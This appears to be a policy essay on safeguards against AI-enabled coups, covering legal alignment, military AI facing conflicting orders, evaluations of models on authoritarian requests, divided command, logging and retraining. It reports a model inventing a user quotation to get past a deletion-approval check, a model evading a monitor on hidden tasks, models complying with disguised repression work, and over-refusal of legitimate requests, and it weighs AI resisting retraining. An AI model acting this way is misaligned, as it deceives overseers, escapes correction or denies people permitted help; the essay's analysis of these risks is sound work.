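*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes "legal alignment" as an emerging research field, and many of its questions are still open. Forethought asks which laws an AI system should have to follow, how it should judge whether an action would break them, and where the duty should apply. A system that stopped whenever it saw a possible violation of any regulation would be useless. Forethought also suggests a narrower duty not to help undermine the constitutional order. This would interfere less with ordinary work,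 but in a political crisis each side tends to accuse the other of undermining that order.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, already asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, just as a human soldier or official might refuse. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts and elections, and acts openly. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids models to take illegal actions and rules out uses that would erode participation in civic processes.

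Anthropic's test is broader than legality. It could cover a president who first got Congress to legalise a power grab, which a strictly law-following system would have to accept. But it also gives more influence to a private company's idea of legitimacy, which was part of the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic. Anthropic also says that its constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so a military model might be an exception.

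### Two branches disagree about an order

Forethought's example of military robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state leaves open what they should do when the two conflict. That question is even harder when nobody has settled what the law requires.

Suppose a president's party is narrowly behind in two states on the night after an election. The president invokes the Insurrection Act and orders automated army units to take custody of the ballots there, saying that armed groups are about to destroy them. The Justice Department advises that the order is lawful. The leaders of both houses of Congress call it a crime, since federal law forbids stationing troops where an election is taking place except to repel armed enemies. They demand that the same units keep federal agents away from the ballots. No court has ruled, and the units could arrive in an hour.

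Obeying the president would be closest to what human soldiers do. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, because an army can't function if every soldier waits for a judge. Congressional leaders have no authority to command troops. But a president with a cooperative lawyer can make almost any order arguably lawful, so an AI system that followed this rule would refuse to help only with a coup that had no plausible legal justification. Even if a court later ruled against the president, half the country would still distrust ballots that the president's machines had held for a week.

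The units could instead wait for a court, and a federal judge can block an order temporarily within hours. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on the chance that the order is unlawful (u), the harm from obeying an unlawful order (H) and the harm from delaying a lawful one (D). Waiting is better if

uH > (1 − u)D, or equivalently u > D/(H + D)

If seizing the ballots unlawfully would do 100 units of harm and a needless delay would do 5, the AI should wait whenever the order has more than about a 5% chance of being unlawful. If missiles were on their way and the two numbers were reversed, it should obey unless that chance was above about 95%. (These numbers are invented.) The harm from delay is the harder one to estimate, because it depends on whether the armed groups exist, and the president controls most of the intelligence about them.

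Waiting can also favour one side. The delay in Seoul in 2024 helped the National Assembly because the lawmakers were ready to vote. But if a few units loyal to the president had already taken the ballots, other units that waited for a judge to rule would be leaving the ballots under the president's control.

The units could refuse both demands and return to base whatever anyone said. This rule is probably the easiest to build and test, and it would keep automated forces out of domestic politics. But the ballots would go to whoever had human police or armed supporters nearby. If the same rule applied to foreign attacks, an enemy could paralyse the army just by getting the president and Congress to disagree about the law.

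Having the AI systems wait for a judge seems best in this case, as long as Congress has written the rule beforehand. A statute could require them to get a judge's approval before using force against an election office, a legislature or a court. It could also keep a panel of judges available at all hours and specify what the systems may do while they wait, such as put out a fire at the counting centre. It would have to make the court's ruling override the president's order. In a foreign attack, the systems would obey the president, and judges would review the decision afterwards.

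The units would also need a way to verify that a ruling was genuine. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. In one internal case, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval to delete something and got past the check by inventing a quotation from the user. Anthropic saw this kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Still, a machine that guards ballots should require a cryptographic signature that only the court can produce.

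### What tests of current models have found

No published test seems to examine what a model in command of armed machines would do if a head of state gave it an unlawful order. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models for safety and legal compliance in military use, but not for whether they would help someone seize power. In the more relevant tests, researchers ask models for help with political repression or with taking power from others.

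In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five AI models on 138 scenarios based on methods that real authoritarians have used, such as mass surveillance and disinformation. The requests had six levels of difficulty. Other AI models scored the answers from 1 to 5, and Hall counted a 4 or 5 as resistance. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most, Grok 4 about half and DeepSeek V3.2 about a fifth. But when Hall hid the purpose in a routine programming task, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in the database of a social credit system.

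A human programmer might well fix that bug too, but might eventually work out what the system was for by reading the news and talking to colleagues. A model that sees one file at a time has fewer chances to find out. Hall had not yet checked the AI judges against human raters, but the result for hidden requests is so lopsided that a few wrong scores probably wouldn't change it much.

Newer models may do better. *The Alignment Tax*, a blog post from Live in the Future, reproduces a July 2026 leaderboard on which Claude Fable 5 resisted 91% of 103 new scenarios. That score would be hard to achieve without catching many of the disguised scenarios. But the post also lists one model at 0% overall and 100% on direct requests, so its figures are weak evidence.

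Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a similar measure, "undermining liberal democracy", which covers planning a coup (including one by a sitting leader), election tampering and political surveillance. It is one of several dozen scores from about 2,600 sessions in which another AI model tries to elicit bad behaviour. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 was much less susceptible to misuse in general than comparable earlier models, but still occasionally helped with extreme requests, including attempts to develop autonomous weapons.

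Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic uses his test in training as well as evaluation. That could make the models safer, but a good score would then be weaker evidence of how they handle requests that weren't in their training, so Hall wants future scenarios kept secret.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests that would shift power and 192 that wouldn't. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power at nobody's expense, 14.5% of those in which somebody else would lose power, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take power from somebody else. For this last kind, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% when an individual would lose power to 41.3% when a whole society would.

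These figures aren't failure rates, because the requests don't specify unlawful methods and some describe ordinary ambitions. A model that refused to help anyone compete for a colleague's job would be annoying and no safer. The increase with scale suggests the models respond to what is at stake. The differences between models are more worrying, because average refusal rates for requests to shift power ranged from 1% to 35%, and a leader who could choose any supplier would choose one whose model rarely refuses.

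Models can also refuse people they should help. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that they turned down about three-quarters of requests for help getting round unjust, absurd or illegitimate rules, often after recognising what was wrong with the rule. In Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026), a newsletter post about the work, the researchers point out that this fits badly with Hall's results, since models will often carry out an authoritarian's instructions but won't help people resist them.

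A determined user may also be able to make a model that behaved well in tests behave badly. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark of 17 models, found that anyone could trivially steer most of them into promoting authoritarianism. Current models therefore provide some protection against an ordinary user who openly asks for help with repression, but much less against an official who hides the purpose or chooses a different model.

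### Dividing command

Even perfectly obedient machines would be less dangerous if no one person could direct many of them. Forethought's coup report recommends that nobody control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers so that a secret loyalty in one company's systems wouldn't affect all of the military's AI. Forethought's more recent policy ideas include technical limits on where weapons can operate and requiring several people to approve an order.

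Suppose at least three of five officials must approve any use of automated forces inside the country, and each has an independent 20% chance of approving an unlawful order. The chance that at least three approve is about 6%, compared with 20% for a single official. If each would approve a lawful order 95% of the time, the group would approve it 99.9% of the time. But if the president appointed five loyalists, each with a 60% chance of approving the unlawful order, the group would approve it about 68% of the time, more often than the 60% for one loyalist deciding alone.

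So it matters a lot who chooses the five, and whether the president can dismiss them. Because the president is commander in chief, courts would probably strike down a law that gave the Speaker of the House a veto over military orders. Congress has a better claim to decide which weapons the army may own, where they may operate and how many officers must confirm an order, because the Constitution lets it make rules for the armed forces.

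The limit would have to be tightest in the capital, where a few hundred robots could decide a coup, while an army abroad might need tens of thousands under a single general. Congress could let commanders direct large automated forces overseas but require the machines to shut down if they entered American territory without separate authorisation.

### Letting the other branches see

Congress and the courts can't enforce these safeguards if they don't know what the government's AI systems are doing. AI companies often can't tell them, because government contracts may forbid a supplier to keep any data about how officials use its model. Forethought wants agencies to log all their use of AI and preserve the logs as federal records. Automated tools would search the logs and send suspicious cases to a congressional committee or to a body like the secret court that approves foreign intelligence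 surveillance. Congress's auditors at GAO would get more capacity to inspect national security systems, and whistleblowers in secret programmes would be free to talk to Congress.

Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle easier to audit than people, because they write out their reasoning and create records automatically. This may become less true. Anthropic's September card describes Mythos 5.1 as better than nearly all its predecessors at controlling what its written reasoning contains. In some tests it was also better than any other model at completing a hidden task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It would be sensible to log AI systems' actions, such as opening files and sending commands, as well as what they write.

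Members of Congress and judges couldn't read the logs of millions of AI workers themselves, so they would need their own AI. Forethought suggests training, custom tools, technical fellowships and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress closed in 1995. Congress should probably buy its AI from a different supplier than the White House does, because an AI system with a secret loyalty to its developer couldn't be trusted to audit its own copies.

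These ideas have a better chance now than a year ago, because the incoming Democratic Congress could attach them to the annual defence and intelligence bills. But a later Congress might not want to investigate a president of its own party. A law requiring automatic reports to both parties' members on the relevant committees would be more useful then, because the minority could raise the alarm even if the chair ignored them.

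One objection to safeguards is that rules slow adoption. Forethought takes this seriously because a democracy that protected itself from its own government and then lost to a foreign autocracy would have gained little. It prefers safeguards that barely reduce capability. Logging seems to meet that standard, while requiring a judge's approval for every military action seems to fall far short of it. Requiring approval only for force against domestic political institutions would almost never delay a war. A country that had already achieved dominance could accept much more delay, but by then its leader might not want any.

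### One project or several

Forethought advises governments not to merge frontier AI projects into one unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks. Several projects can inspect each other's models, give worried employees somewhere else to work, and supply AI to different branches of government.

The best argument for merging the companies' AI projects is that competitors race. A company two months ahead of its rivals may skip a month of safety tests, whereas a single project could take the time to run them. It would also have fewer sites to guard against spies. It is less clear that merging would reduce racing overall, because China would still be competing and might see an American government project as a bigger threat than several companies. The government could also reduce some of the danger by requiring every company to run the same tests before training or using a more powerful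 model.

Starting with several projects would also be an easier mistake to fix than starting with one. A government can merge several projects later, but it would have much more trouble splitting up a single project that had become more capable than the government itself. This favours keeping several for now, at least while they stay close enough in capability to check each other. Cotra's proposal that companies sell any model they use internally would help keep them close.

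If a crisis led to a single project anyway, officials would probably use whatever plan already existed. Forethought would like someone to prepare one that divides power among several parties on a governing board, requires outside audits, works under secrecy rules and expires unless Congress renews it. The plan would also guarantee access to the models, so that no one company ended up in control.

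A project shared with allies would add board members whom the president couldn't dismiss. British or Japanese officials might notice if the president began using the system against domestic opponents, and they could speak out more safely than American employees. But an ally that depended on American protection might stay quiet about a coup as long as it kept its access to the AI. Sharing a project is therefore more promising for protecting allies from the United States than for protecting Americans from their president.

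### A leader who removes the safeguards

Hall concedes in Free Systems that the chief executive of a leading AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails. A president could likewise dismiss the officials who have to approve orders, reclassify the logs and buy a more obedient model. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of the safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives several reasons to adopt them anyway.

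Some safeguards are outside the leader's control. A president can't easily change terms of service that a company enforces technically, or abolish a congressional committee. Others become harder to remove once they work smoothly and people understand the reasons for them. Removing safeguards also takes time and attracts attention. If a president had to remove four, and each attempt had a 30% chance of provoking enough resistance to stop the plan, the chance of removing all four would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The real chance could be higher, since a president who removes one safeguard will probably find the next easier to remove.

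The safeguards might also deter a leader from trying. Forethought suggests that many leaders would consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. A president who has just lost an election and already commands an army of obedient robots has that opportunity. If the president first had to replace the robots' software, persuade three officials and hide the logs, the attempt would be long and risky, and the president might decide to leave office instead. In terms of Przeworski's model, partial safeguards lower the chance that defiance succeeds, which can change an opportunist's decision even though they wouldn't stop somebody who had spent years preparing. Safeguards are also less useful once the leader has AI that can plan how to remove them.

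Leaders may have reasons to accept limits on themselves. A president has to worry about what an AI company's executives could do, the executives have to worry about the president, and both have to worry about whoever comes next. In December 2026 neither major party knows who will win the White House in 2028, so each has some reason to want limits on the winner's control of AI. That reason would disappear if one party became confident of staying in power.

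### Who trains the AI, and who can correct it

Whoever trains an AI system decides which orders it refuses, so its refusals can protect a regime as well as a constitution. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the country was China than when it was a foreign or fictional one. They also refused more when a request would help people organise, even for peaceful activities in support of the government. An autocrat who feared crowds would want this pattern, but the experiments can't show whether regulation or something else in the models' development caused it.

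Some of the trainer's power can also be divided. Forethought recommends that developers publish how they intend their models to behave, that several independent groups test whether the models behave that way, and that auditors examine the training data and code for secret loyalties. Security would have to stop even senior executives from secretly altering a model. Outsiders could most easily impose these measures before training, when the developers don't yet have the more powerful system that might help them resist.

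The safeguard also lasts only as long as nobody can retrain the model without permission. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from open-weight models with modest extra training, and an agency with a copy of the weights could do the same. Letting only the company hold the weights would prevent this, but it would give the company leverage over the armed forces.

AI could be built to defend the constitution against everyone, including its developers, and to resist retraining. That would stop a president or chief executive from changing its loyalties, but it would also stop anyone from fixing its mistakes. If it misapplied the rule on emergencies, Congress and the president could agree that it was wrong and still be unable to change it. Such a system would also have made the legal mistakes of 1850 very hard to correct, even if it had interpreted the law perfectly.

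The dilemma is less severe if AI can refuse an order without resisting correction. Anthropic chose this approach in Claude's constitution, which says Claude should refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power and should withdraw its help if Anthropic itself engages in extreme misconduct. But Claude shouldn't lie, sabotage, escape, or resist shutdown or retraining. People don't have to trust such a system with the power to defeat a government, but it can't defeat a coup, and a plotter can switch it off and bring in an obedient replacement.

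The remedy would be to make retraining and replacing military AI slow and to require more than one body's approval. Suppose a change to the AI's legal rules needed approval from the executive and a panel of judges, public notice to Congress, and a 60-day wait. A plotter who lost an election in November would have trouble changing whose orders the machines follow before the new president took office in January, but the country could still correct a genuine mistake by spring. For urgent faults, any one of the approving bodies could have the power to switch the machines off, but no single body could turn them back on with new instructions. The country would then need enough human soldiers to defend it while the machines were off.
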